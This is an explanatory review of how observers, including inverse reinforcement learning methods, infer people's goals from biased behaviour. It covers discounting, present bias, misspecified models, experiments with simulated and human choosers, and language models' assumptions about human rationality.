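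Even with the smoker's beliefs and discount factor settled, his four unknown rewards must be inferred from only two known probabilities. Economists often make up for the missing information with an anchor, an action in each situation whose reward they claim to know. In a recent study of people reading serialized fiction, the researchers set the reward for giving up on the story at zero. In the kiosk example, setting the reward for "leave without buying" at zero rules out account B. But if the smoker does hate leaving empty-handed, the anchor and the rewards inferred from it are wrong, even though the model still fits his behaviour perfectly.

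Without an anchor, a reward function that gives each action the natural logarithm of its probability will fit anybody's choices. Actions chosen 73 and 27 per cent of the time, for example, get rewards of −0.31 and −1.31. In the economists' version of noisy rationality, these rewards make the future worth exactly zero from every situation, so the person appears to act only on immediate reward. This is a noisy version of the greedy decomposition, in which the smoker is perfectly rational and his habits are his goals.

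A change of environment can help where more data from the same environment cannot. If the kiosk closes and the smoker stops walking down the street, that is evidence against account B. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to recover the rewards up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. They also cite work showing that experts with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. These results hold only if the observer has the right model of choice in every environment, and researchers can rarely change a person's surroundings for an experiment.

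An observer can answer some questions without recovering the full reward function, however. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that some predictions about new environments are the same for every reward function that fits the data.

### The gym membership

Most of these results assume that people discount future rewards by a constant fraction per step, which rules out the preference reversals seen in temptation. Skalse and Abate drop this assumption. Their main example is a customer who can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she enjoys the benefits one step later. Buying is worth −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits +30 and going home 0. She weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t).

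| Plan | Value before buying | Value after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise and enjoy the benefits | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |
| Go home without exercising | −1 if she buys first, 0 if she doesn't | 0 |

Before buying, she thinks the best plan is to join and exercise. Once she has joined, she would rather go home. What she actually does depends on how she handles the conflict. A resolute customer sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive one joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees this and never joins. So one reward function and one discount rule can produce three different policies, and "she discounts hyperbolically" is not yet a complete model of choice. (Constant-fraction discounting is the only kind that never produces such conflicts.)

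Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann noise to all three types and ask what an observer could learn from the exact policy. They give a complete answer for the naive and sophisticated types. Two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when, in each situation, switching from one to the other changes the value of every action by the same amount, with values calculated as that type of person would calculate them. For any choice of these amounts, there is a reward function that produces the shift, so some ambiguity always remains. The proof covers environments in which every sequence of choices eventually ends.

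The gym shows how much damage the ambiguity can do. Suppose that the observer knows the customer is naive, knows her discount rule, and knows how noisy her choices are. Both of these reward functions fit:

| Action | Original rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 | +1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoy the benefits | +30 | 0 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 |

Under either set of rewards, she thinks buying is better than going home by 1, and at the gym door she thinks exercising is worse than going home by 1, so her choice probabilities are identical. But suppose an assistant wants to help her and counts all her rewards equally, whenever they arrive. With the original rewards, joining and exercising is worth 13, and the assistant should try to get her through the door. With the alternative rewards, she likes having the membership card but exercising does nothing for her,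 so the best plan is to buy the membership and go home.

The two accounts can differ this much because the observer sees only how she trades one moment against another. Her choices stay the same if the 30 at the end is replaced with 15 added to exercising, which is what the 30 is worth to her at the gym door, and 2 added to buying. But these additions total only 17, a loss of 13 for anyone who weighs the future equally with the present.

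Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. Suppose the observer uses the inferred rewards to predict what someone with a different discount rule would do. If the two rules weight the next step differently relative to the present, then for any true reward function there is another that produces the same observed behaviour but a different policy under the new rule. The new rule can be ordinary constant-fraction discounting, which one would probably use to correct the customer's impatience. The theorem applies to resolute, naive and sophisticated people, and to nearly every environment in which actions affect what happens next.

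The result doesn't imply that the true and false reward functions will always be far apart, and it assumes that the observer has no outside information about the rewards. Adding some makes a large difference in the gym example. If the observer knows that paying the fee is worth −1 and going home is worth 0, the naive customer's purchase shows that she expected the rest of the plan to be worth 2. Exercising and its benefits are together worth 2 in advance and −1 at the door only if their rewards are −16 and +30 respectively, so her mistaken purchase reveals her goal completely.

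It is harder to infer what the sophisticated customer wants. She declines to join because she knows she wouldn't exercise, but someone who values exercise at −1 and its benefits at 0 would also decline. Knowing the price of the membership doesn't help. Beth revealed what she wanted by taking a detour around the donut store, but this customer has no comparable option that would reveal what she wants.

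Without random errors, she would also never reach the gym door, so the observer would have no record of what she would do there. Economists face the same difficulty with spending data. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) found that it is very hard to test for inconsistent preferences using only the choices people actually reach, but that the problem becomes tractable in a more abstract setting with several observations.

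### Late payments and changed minds

In the gym example, the observer knows the discount rule exactly. Economists usually want to estimate it, ideally from ordinary records such as when people pay their bills. Their standard model multiplies the value of anything that isn't immediate by a present-bias factor, which was 0.5 in the earlier example of putting off quitting and is 1 for someone with no bias. The model also includes a long-run discount factor, which is close to 1 over a few weeks.

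A person who does a task at the last minute may be procrastinating, or may have no bias and have waited because the next day might be more convenient. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, ask whether an observer can tell these two reasons apart. In their model, the payoff from doing the task is drawn at random each day from the same distribution. The observer knows the exact probability that the person will do the task on each day if they haven't done it yet.

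In one example, two people each have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias. The other has a present-bias factor of 0.8, knows it, and faces a somewhat different distribution of the daily hassle of paying. If they still haven't paid by the last day, each has a probability of just over 73 per cent of paying then, and their probabilities differ by at most half a percentage point on any day.

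Heidhues and Strack prove that, in their model, the probability of doing the task never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's biases. They also prove that any sequence of probabilities that never falls is compatible with any present-bias factor and any long-run discount factor, for some distribution of payoffs. This holds both for people who foresee their bias perfectly and for those who don't foresee it at all.

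Each day the person does the task if its payoff exceeds the value of waiting. That value drops as the deadline approaches because fewer chances remain. The observer can explain any rise in the probability of doing the task by assuming that enough payoffs lie between yesterday's value of waiting and today's. Changing the distribution of payoffs also changes the value of waiting, so the difficult part of the proof is to show that some distribution still matches the observed probabilities once this effect is included.

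Even if the observer knows the average and variance of the payoffs, a perfectly patient person with no bias can still produce any of these sequences if the penalty for missing the deadline is unknown. It helps more to also learn how much the person would pay each day to have someone else deal with the task. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, five days of such answers were nearly useless, but twenty days gave a tight estimate of the present-bias factor, provided that the long-run discount factor was known.

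A series of deadlines may not reveal much more than a single one in practice. In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) simulated a task with deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60 and a penalty for missing each. The probability of completing the task rises before each deadline and drops afterwards, so Heidhues and Strack's proof doesn't carry over directly. But after they adjusted the spread of costs, a person with a present-bias factor of 0.8 behaved almost exactly like one with no bias. Someone who knew the form of the cost distribution could tell the two apart with enough data, but Heffetz and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so in practice.

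People without time inconsistency can still reverse their choices, even though a reversal looks like much stronger evidence of bias than a delay. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20 per cent chose it when they got a surprise chance to change their minds on the day. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that people with no time inconsistency could produce these numbers.

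Suppose that on any given day a person has an 80 per cent chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit, and a 20 per cent chance of feeling stuffed and preferring the healthy one by 5 units. Someone who doesn't know in advance which they will prefer should order the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38 per cent of people don't know and 62 per cent do, then 38 + 0.2 × 62, or about 50 per cent, will order the healthy snack in advance. Only 20 per cent will want it on the day, so about 30 per cent will switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody will switch the other way.

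This story is a bit contrived, but the theorem behind it applies well beyond snacks. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as how much work to do today, and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Strack and Taubinsky prove that, if the observer knows a person's full advance ranking, the data can rule out consistency only when the person ranks one option above another in advance and then reverses that ranking every time. They know of no experiment of this type that has found this pattern.

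Strack and Taubinsky argue against assuming that people's circumstances change little within a week. Their evidence comes from a food-delivery experiment that measured people's tendency to switch to unhealthier food on two occasions. The correlation between the two occasions was only 0.2 to 0.33, so stable differences between people explain 4 to 11 per cent of the variation. This is good evidence that something changes between occasions, but it doesn't show that people are consistent on average, since everyone could share a bias and also vary from day to day.

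Strack and Taubinsky also identify a way out, which is to measure preferences in a unit whose value doesn't change between the two occasions. Suppose that someone would give up $1 of later income, when asked in advance, to get the healthy snack. On the day they would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack with probability 0.8 and $5 for the healthy one with probability 0.2. Their average valuation of the healthy snack on the day is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1, or 20 cents. A consistent person's average would still be $1, so changing circumstances can't explain the drop. The method needs later money to be worth the same to a hungry person as to a full one, which is plausible for small sums. (Asking whether people would pay to restrict their own later choices does not remove the ambiguity.)

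Even a successful test of this kind would leave open which of the two valuations expresses the person's goal.

### People who are still finding out what they like

All of these models describe people who already know their own rewards. Someone new to a film service may watch a few romances and a documentary before discovering that they like thrillers, so their early choices are poor evidence of their tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees what such a person chooses but not how much they enjoy it, and prove results for two kinds of learner.

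A no-regret learner makes mistakes but can learn by any method that shrinks their average loss per choice towards zero over time. A Boltzmann learner chooses by the noisy-rationality formula, using increasingly accurate estimates of their own rewards. The observer might want to know the person's best action, the noisy policy they would follow if they knew their rewards, or the full reward function.

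| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Open |
| The noisy policy that the true rewards imply | Impossible | Open |
| The full reward function | Impossible | Possible |

"Possible" here means that the observer's average error goes to zero, and "impossible" means that no method can guarantee this.

An observer can find a no-regret learner's best action by guessing that it is the learner's most recent one. The observer then makes the same mistakes as the learner, one step later. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's, so the observer's average loss also goes to zero. When the best action depends on the situation, the observer can guess the last action the learner took in that situation.

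An observer cannot recover the full reward function, because a no-regret learner may never show how bad the alternatives are. Suppose a viewer watches thrillers every night from the start. The viewer has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every genre equally. The record is the same in both cases, so any guess about the other genres will be badly wrong in at least one of them, however long the record gets. An assistant that had learned only the viewer's favourite genre would have no basis for choosing what to suggest when the thrillers ran out.

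A Boltzmann learner's slips do show how bad the alternatives are. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and applies the noisy-rationality formula in reverse to estimate the rewards. Early choices distort the count, but their effect shrinks as more choices are observed. If the person's total error about their own rewards grows like the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows at nearly the same rate, so the average error after 10,000 choices would be roughly a tenth of the average error after 100. As with any noisy choice, the observer has to fix the overall level of the rewards by convention.

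Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the other two questions about Boltzmann learners open. They conjecture that a good method exists for the noisy policy, and prove that such a method would also find the best action. The best action looks easier to find when a person faces the same choice repeatedly. If an observer estimates every reward to within some small error, the action with the highest estimated reward is worse than the best one by at most twice that error. So the result for the full reward function already seems to give a guarantee for the best action in this simple case, though perhaps not at the rate they conjecture.

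Both kinds of learner eventually choose correctly, or nearly correctly, so these results are more relevant to film tastes than to smoking. A smoker who never learns that quitting would help is not a no-regret learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that even the Boltzmann learner is a poor model of human limitations, because a person would need perfect estimates of their rewards to follow its formula exactly.

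### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

Every positive result so far depends on having the right model of how people choose, which nobody has. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model completely free of error will never be realistic. They therefore ask whether a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. For the standard models, they derive exact conditions on how far a person's behaviour can depart from the model before the inferred rewards become wrong.

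The noisy-rationality formula shows why the answer can go either way. For a single choice, the inferred gap between two options is ln(p/q)/β, where p and q are the probabilities of choosing them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove, as a step in their argument, that the error in any inferred reward is at most

2 × (largest error in a choice probability) / (β × smallest choice probability)

where the smallest probability is the lowest that any option has, in either the observed or the true policy. If β = 1, everyone chooses every option at least 10 per cent of the time, and the model is off by 1 percentage point, then no reward is off by more than 0.2. Errors of that size will rarely matter.

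The guarantee fails when some options are rarely chosen. For example, a driver nearly always takes the main road. She would choose a slow detour one time in 1,000 and a dangerous mountain road one time in a million, so with β = 1 the mountain road's reward is ln(1,000), or 6.9, lower than the detour's. If a confusing sign also sends her up the mountain road by mistake on one trip in 500, her choice probabilities change by only about 0.002. But an observer who doesn't know about the sign would see her take the mountain road about twice as often as the detour, and infer that its reward is 0.7 higher. If the main road closed, an assistant relying on these inferred rewards would send her over the mountain. If the rare options were rarer still, the error in the rewards could be arbitrarily large with no increase in the error in the model.

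Some mistakes in the model are harmless. An observer who assumes the wrong value of β will infer rewards from a single choice that are all too large or all too small by the same factor, but will still rank the options correctly. The size of the error matters less than whether it favours particular options. Skalse and Abate also cite work on observers who are wrong about which options the person had, and say this can sometimes be catastrophic.

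One might hope that a seriously wrong model would at least fit the data badly. In an example from Heidhues and Strack, it doesn't. A person with no present bias has five days to complete a task, and the payoffs come from a uniform distribution, in which every value within a range is equally likely. The analyst knows the exact probability of completion on each day, the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, and the long-run discount factor. The only mistake is in the shape of the distribution. These are the estimates if the analyst also assumes that the person doesn't foresee any bias:

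| Assumed shape of the payoffs | Estimated present-bias factor | Squared error of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.002 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.008 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.040 |

The logistic shape corresponds to noisy rationality when there are two options. An analyst who tried the four wrong shapes and kept the best fit would conclude that the person has a factor of about 0.82, and the fit would be good enough that, with real data, the analyst would have little reason to doubt this conclusion. More data may not help, because in a variant where the true factor was 0.9, the estimates moved further from the truth as the number of days increased.

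Strack and Taubinsky give a more extreme case. People plan to split a job equally between two days, but when the first day comes they do 45 per cent of it on average. Models that fit these data exactly can give a present-bias factor anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what the analyst assumes about when people find out how hard each day will be and how quickly effort becomes unpleasant. A factor of 0.15 means an overwhelming preference for the present, while 8.17 means that people care far more about tomorrow than today.

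Independent knowledge of the rewards can sometimes show that the observer has assumed the wrong model. The naive gym customer, with β = 1, joins 73 per cent of the time and, once she has joined, exercises 27 per cent of the time. If the observer wrongly assumes that she weighs all future rewards equally, how often she exercises implies that exercising and its benefits are together worth −1 to her, which gives her no reason to join. If the observer also knows that the fee is worth −1 to her, the model predicts that she will join only 27 per cent of the time, not the 73 per cent observed. An observer who didn't know the fee's value to her would conclude that she enjoys owning a membership card, and the model would fit the data perfectly.

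## Experiments with simulated and human choosers

An observer who misreads the gym customer may never find out, because nobody has a list of her true rewards to check against. Researchers avoid this problem by programming the chooser themselves. They pick a reward function, add a bias, let the program act, and see how much of the reward function an observer can recover from its actions. Volunteers can't simply replace the programs because, as *Human irrationality* points out, an experimenter who asked them what they want would have to assume that the biases in their behaviour don't also distort their answers.

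Simulated choosers have only the biases that somebody thought to program. Studies of real people don't have this limitation, but it is much harder to tell whether their results are correct.

### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

Nobody knows the right model of human error, so *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether one can be learned from data. The paper gives the example of a student who starts an assignment a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long work takes can see that the student wanted to finish on time, but one who attributes everything to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the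 student could enjoy writing it again.

The simulated choosers moved around 14×14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One planned perfectly, and two discounted future rewards hyperbolically, one naive and one sophisticated. A short-sighted chooser noticed only nearby rewards, an overconfident one underestimated the chance that a move would go wrong, and an underconfident one overestimated it. Shah and colleagues ran each of these six with and without Boltzmann noise, making twelve choosers. They used 8,000 demonstrations in every experiment.

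The observer modelled the chooser with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Training can adjust the network until it plans like the chooser. It can also hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the network's policy matches the observed one.

Since any reward function fits any behaviour, the observer also needs assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a chooser plans in the same way on every grid. That still allows the opposite goals paired with a reversed planner, so they tried two methods that assume more. In one, the observer knows the rewards in 7,000 of the demonstrations, learns the planner from those, and uses it to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other, the observer knows no rewards but starts with a network that imitates a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and its estimates of the rewards together. For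 comparison, they also trained the network to imitate a perfect or a noisily rational planner and then kept it fixed.

To score each method, they planned perfectly for the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward the plan collected, as a percentage of the most it could have collected:

| What the observer assumes or learns | Six choosers without noise | Six choosers with noise | All twelve |
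|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal choice | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learns planner and rewards together, from a near-rational start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |

Learning the planner did best overall, but much of its lead came from not having to guess whether the chooser made random errors. When choosers made no random errors, assuming optimal choice did just as well, even though five of the six choosers had a systematic bias. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because an observer who assumes perfect choice will still find the best square if the chooser eventually reaches it, and going there and staying put is close to the best plan. Learning the planner helped most clearly with hyperbolic discounters who also made random errors. For the naive discounter, it earned 98.5 per cent, compared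 with 77.3 per cent for assuming noisy rationality.

Using a network to plan reduced the observer's reward. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planning calculation, the observer earned 98.1 per cent when it observed the perfect chooser, compared with 86.9 per cent using the planner learned from known rewards. The exact calculation averaged 95.8 per cent over all six choosers without noise, although it was wrong about five of them. Shah and colleagues concluded that the observer lost more by planning approximately than it gained by adapting to biases. This may not hold for networks better than those of 2019.

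### Good predictions from a useless reward function

The method without known rewards depends heavily on its near-rational start. When Shah and colleagues trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch, the observer earned 2.6 per cent of the available reward. Yet the same method was the best at predicting behaviour. On new grids, with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect chooser's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version with the near-rational start. (Several moves are often equally good, so no method could get close to 100.)

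Joint training only fits behaviour, so a pattern can end up in either the planner or the reward function without affecting the fit. Without the near-rational start, nearly everything seems to have ended up in the planner. The inferred rewards earned the same 2.6 per cent for all twelve choosers, so they probably contained almost no information about the choosers' goals. Such a planner is close to the indifferent planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which produces the right behaviour whatever the reward. Ordinary training produced something like the planner they had to construct deliberately.

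By contrast, the exact planning calculation predicted only 25.7 per cent of the perfect chooser's moves, when guessing among the five possible moves would have got 20 per cent right, but it recovered nearly all of the reward. Anyone who chose between these methods by how well they predicted moves on new grids would have picked the one that had learned nothing about the chooser's goal.

Starting from a perfect planner avoids this by assuming that people are mostly trying to get what they want, with some success. The assumption is reasonable for a walk across a grid but doubtful for someone who gives in to temptation every day. The method with known rewards doesn't need this assumption, but it does need tasks in which the observer already knows the person's goal. A researcher could pay the smoker to solve puzzles, presumably making money the goal. But the smoker may plan differently when cigarettes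 are involved, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### How a bias can reveal a goal

In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, an observer who knew exactly how a person was irrational could often infer that person's goals more easily than a rational person's.

In one example, an optimist stands near a hole on an icy 5×5 grid. Each move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and slips sideways otherwise. Falling into the hole costs 10. One prize is up the grid and another is down, and the observer wants to know whether the person values them at 4 and 1 or at 1 and 4. A rational person steps away from the hole in either case, so the observer learns nothing about the prizes from this step. The optimist risks falling in and heads for the larger prize, so the observer can tell from a single step which prize the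 person values more.

The simulated optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ωv), where v is the value of the outcome and ω is 3.16, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a direct route gives a 90 per cent chance of a prize worth 4 and a 10 per cent chance of falling into the hole, which is worth −10. The weights are 0.9 × exp(12.6) and 0.1 × exp(−31.6), so the optimist assigns falling a probability of less than one in a billion billion. Its decision therefore depends only on the prizes.

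An observer can learn about a person's goal only from behaviour that would have been different under another goal. Good judgement sometimes makes people with different goals act alike, because they all avoid the same dangers. This happened in a simulation of a driver merging into traffic, in which the observer considered four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward function, and the observer typically gave the true one a probability of 25 per cent, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the reward function gave enough weight to speed, and the typical probability rose to 50 per cent.

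The researchers also tested eight kinds of irrationality in each of 20 randomly generated environments. Given enough data, seven of the eight, at some strength, made the chooser's goals easier to infer than a rational chooser's. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses. The results depended heavily on the strength of the bias, and extreme versions often made the goals harder to infer.

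All of this requires the right model of the bias. If the observer assumed noisy rationality instead, its estimate of the person's goals could end up worse than its original guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small prize because a larger one is too far away to notice. A noisily rational person would do this only if the small prize were worth nearly as much to them as the large one, so the observer concludes that it is.

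The model did not have to be perfect, though. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. So did an observer who knew that the person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it. This suggests that even a rough diagnosis of the smoker as impatient could be useful. But the observers in these simulations chose from at most a few dozen candidate reward functions, and their other assumptions were correct.

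### A model that considers several kinds of mistake

Evans and colleagues gave their observer, a computer model, the harder task of inferring a person's bias and goal together from a walk through the grid of streets, like Alice's or Beth's. The model includes many possible people, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how noisy their choices are, and whether they discount the future hyperbolically. Those who do also differ in how steeply they discount, and can be naive or sophisticated. The model starts by treating all of these settings as equally likely within fixed limits. It then calculates how likely each possible person would be to take the observed walk and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

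To represent temptation, the model divides the reward from each restaurant into an immediate part and a part that arrives one step later. As a made-up example, suppose a donut gives Alice only an immediate reward, worth 6, and the vegetarian café gives her only a delayed reward, worth u. As before, a reward d steps away has the weight 1/(1+d).

At the start, the nearer donut store is five steps away and the café is eight. A donut is therefore worth 6/6 = 1 and the café is worth u/10, so Alice sets off for the café only if u is more than 10. On the way, she comes within one step of the other donut store, with the café three steps away. A donut is now worth 6/2 = 3 and the café is worth u/5, so she goes into the donut store only if u is less than 15. If Alice is naive and makes no random errors, the café must be worth between 10 and 15 to her, which means she prefers it to a donut, but not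 by enough to pass the donut store once she is near it.

Alice passed up a nearer donut store that was just as good, so under the model either she is naive or her choices are very noisy.

### Three experiments with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested whether people would draw the same conclusions as the model. In their first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk, which ends at the donut store, or Beth's detour to the café. Participants knew that the person in the picture had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations taken from the most common answers in a pilot study. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. Explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk scored lower.

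These judges clearly recognized temptation, but they had already seen evidence about the person's goal. In the second experiment, 31 people saw Alice's walk and 40 saw Beth's. They saw no earlier walks and were not told that the person was well informed. They wrote their own explanations, and gave false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. Alice, for example, might not have known that the nearer donut store was open, or might have liked the other one better. Beth might have been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed.

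The model also ranked these explanations above temptation, and the example with u shows why. Temptation explains Alice's walk only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, while a preference for the second donut store would explain it for a wide range. An observer who starts with only the smoker's purchases might therefore reasonably be slow to think of temptation.

The third experiment came closest to the smoker's case. Fifty people saw the same person make three trips, two to the donut store and one to the café, and judged which restaurant the person preferred. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, despite having chosen it less often, and 54 per cent of the human judges also picked the café. A version of the model without time inconsistency favoured the donut store and could explain the trip to the café only as a random error.

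The match between 59 and 54 is weaker evidence than it looks. Fifty-four per cent is 27 of the 50 judges, and Evans and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The two numbers also measure different things. If every judge had thought the café was 59 per cent likely and had named the likelier restaurant, all 50 would have named the café. The result is better evidence against the simpler theory that people infer preferences by counting visits. If they did, nearly everyone would have chosen the donut store, and about half did not.

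Agreement with human judges also can't show that an inference is correct. If people make a consistent mistake when they judge others, a model that makes the same mistake will score well. Evans and colleagues relied on human judgments because people have a lot of practice at interpreting one another's behavior in everyday situations, but they listed finding a different standard as a priority for later work.

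### Inferring what drivers overlook

An observer who already knows the goal can try to infer the bias instead. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer biases in attention. Their model assumes that a driver plans perfectly, but with a simplified picture of the road that leaves out some objects. Which objects the driver includes depends on how much they matter to the plan, on a fixed amount of mental effort for each one, and on habit. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California might habitually overlook ice, while someone from North Dakota would look out for it.

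They simulated 1,000 drivers, each making 125 trips on small road layouts. Their method was good at recovering drivers' habits of attending to or ignoring ice and traffic cones, but did worse with parked cars. Drivers lose 10 points for hitting a cone, and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. They therefore tend to pay attention to parked cars whatever their habits, so those habits have little effect on what they do.

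Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver's tendency to overlook ice as a liking for it. They fitted the method to 100 of the driver's trips, allowing it to add a liking for ice and adjust the driver's noise and patience. Even the best fit was poor. The fitted driver moved more erratically than the original and sometimes missed the destination. It also mostly crossed only one of two ice patches, whereas the original driver had crossed both about equally often.

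This is more encouraging than the parking-fine example, in which a biased person and an unbiased one behaved almost identically, because here the wrong model fits noticeably badly. It might have fitted better with a freer choice of reward function, however, and other biases produce no noticeable misfit. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user with a fixed distortion in how they perceive outcomes can act exactly like an unbiased user in a different environment, although an observer who intervenes can expose confirmation bias.

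The method also worked in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers in these scenes and could recover their attention habits from 80 trips each, or about 12 minutes of driving. The surrounding cars followed paths that real people had driven, but the 215 drivers were still programs, and the observer was given their reward function.

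### How far ahead real people look

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used real people in two tasks. In one, 52 participants crossed a simulated road on foot within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 participants drove along a simulated highway and tried to overtake every car. Standard IRL assumes that people take all future rewards into account. Kim and colleagues assume instead that each person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. Their method trains several planners with different horizons, from 2 to 10 steps for pedestrians and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for drivers. It then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

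They tested the methods on episodes that they had kept out of the training data. This is how often each method's top prediction matched what the participant did, in per cent:

| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| IRL with foresight that varies by situation | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Plain imitation, with no reward function | 68.9 | 79.4 |

A more realistic planner improved the predictions by about 9 or 10 percentage points, but plain imitation, which doesn't infer any goals, still predicted better. For the drivers, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision predicted as well as imitation.

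The better predictions don't necessarily mean that the method inferred people's goals more accurately. Its inferred rewards correlated with those from standard IRL at about 0.75 on average for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two training runs of the same method agreed only slightly more closely for pedestrians, and about as closely for drivers. So changing the planner changed the predictions a lot but the inferred goals fairly little. Where the two methods disagree, we can't tell which is closer to the truth, because the true rewards are unknown. Kim and colleagues also removed one ambiguity by assuming there were no rewards that a person gains on arriving somewhere and loses on leaving, like those that made the smoker seem to love walking to the kiosk.

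Questionnaires provided an independent check on the planner, but not on the goals. Among pedestrians, the inferred foresight varied less for more anxious people, with a correlation of −0.30. Controlling for performance in the game weakened this to −0.23, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 52 people. Among drivers, more impulsive people changed their foresight more when they came up behind another car, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment. But this measure of foresight was only weakly reproducible from one training run to the next, so it's too early to treat it as a stable trait.

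### Language models as judges of people's goals

Language models learn from much writing about human weakness, so they might supply the model of human error that nobody has managed to write down. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, all from 2024.

They first asked the models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50 per cent chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems, each with data from at least 15 people. A perfectly rational gambler, in the simplest sense, always picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. People's real choices correlated at 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of those choices correlated at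 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with what people did. Among the Llama models, the larger one predicted more rational choices than the smaller one. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions came closer to people's actual choices.

The models also inferred what a person likes from which of several sets of objects the person picked. Over 47 such choices, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.95 with those of a rational model and at 0.97 with those of human judges. Earlier psychological studies had found that people interpret one another's choices as if they were rational, even though they often choose irrationally themselves. GPT-4o also tended to interpret choices as rational.

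Using human judges as the standard is risky, because GPT-4o's inferences about what other people want matched theirs almost perfectly, yet it greatly overestimated how rationally people choose. Human judges can do better when a weakness is familiar, as in the first donut experiment, but the researchers in that experiment had told them a good deal about the person.

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could infer a person's goals when the person's beliefs might be false. They tested the May 2024 version in November 2024. In one set of problems, a man called Jason can take fruit from a box beside him or from a basket about 50 steps away, and he may be wrong about what each contains. If he believes the box holds only apples and the basket only oranges, and he walks to the basket, he presumably wants an orange, even if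 the basket turns out to be full of apples.

A second set of problems had the same logical structure but a different setting. A visitor to a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, and may be wrong about which is an action film and which is a romance. Someone with a general understanding of people should judge corresponding problems in the two sets in much the same way.

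In both settings, GPT-4o's predictions of what the person would do matched a model of human reasoning better than simpler alternatives. The correlation between its inferences in the two settings was 0.78 for what the person believed, but only 0.18 for what the person wanted. A correlation as low as 0.18 suggests that GPT-4o had no consistent method for working out what people want, although some difference is reasonable because waiting for a film is not quite the same as walking across a room.

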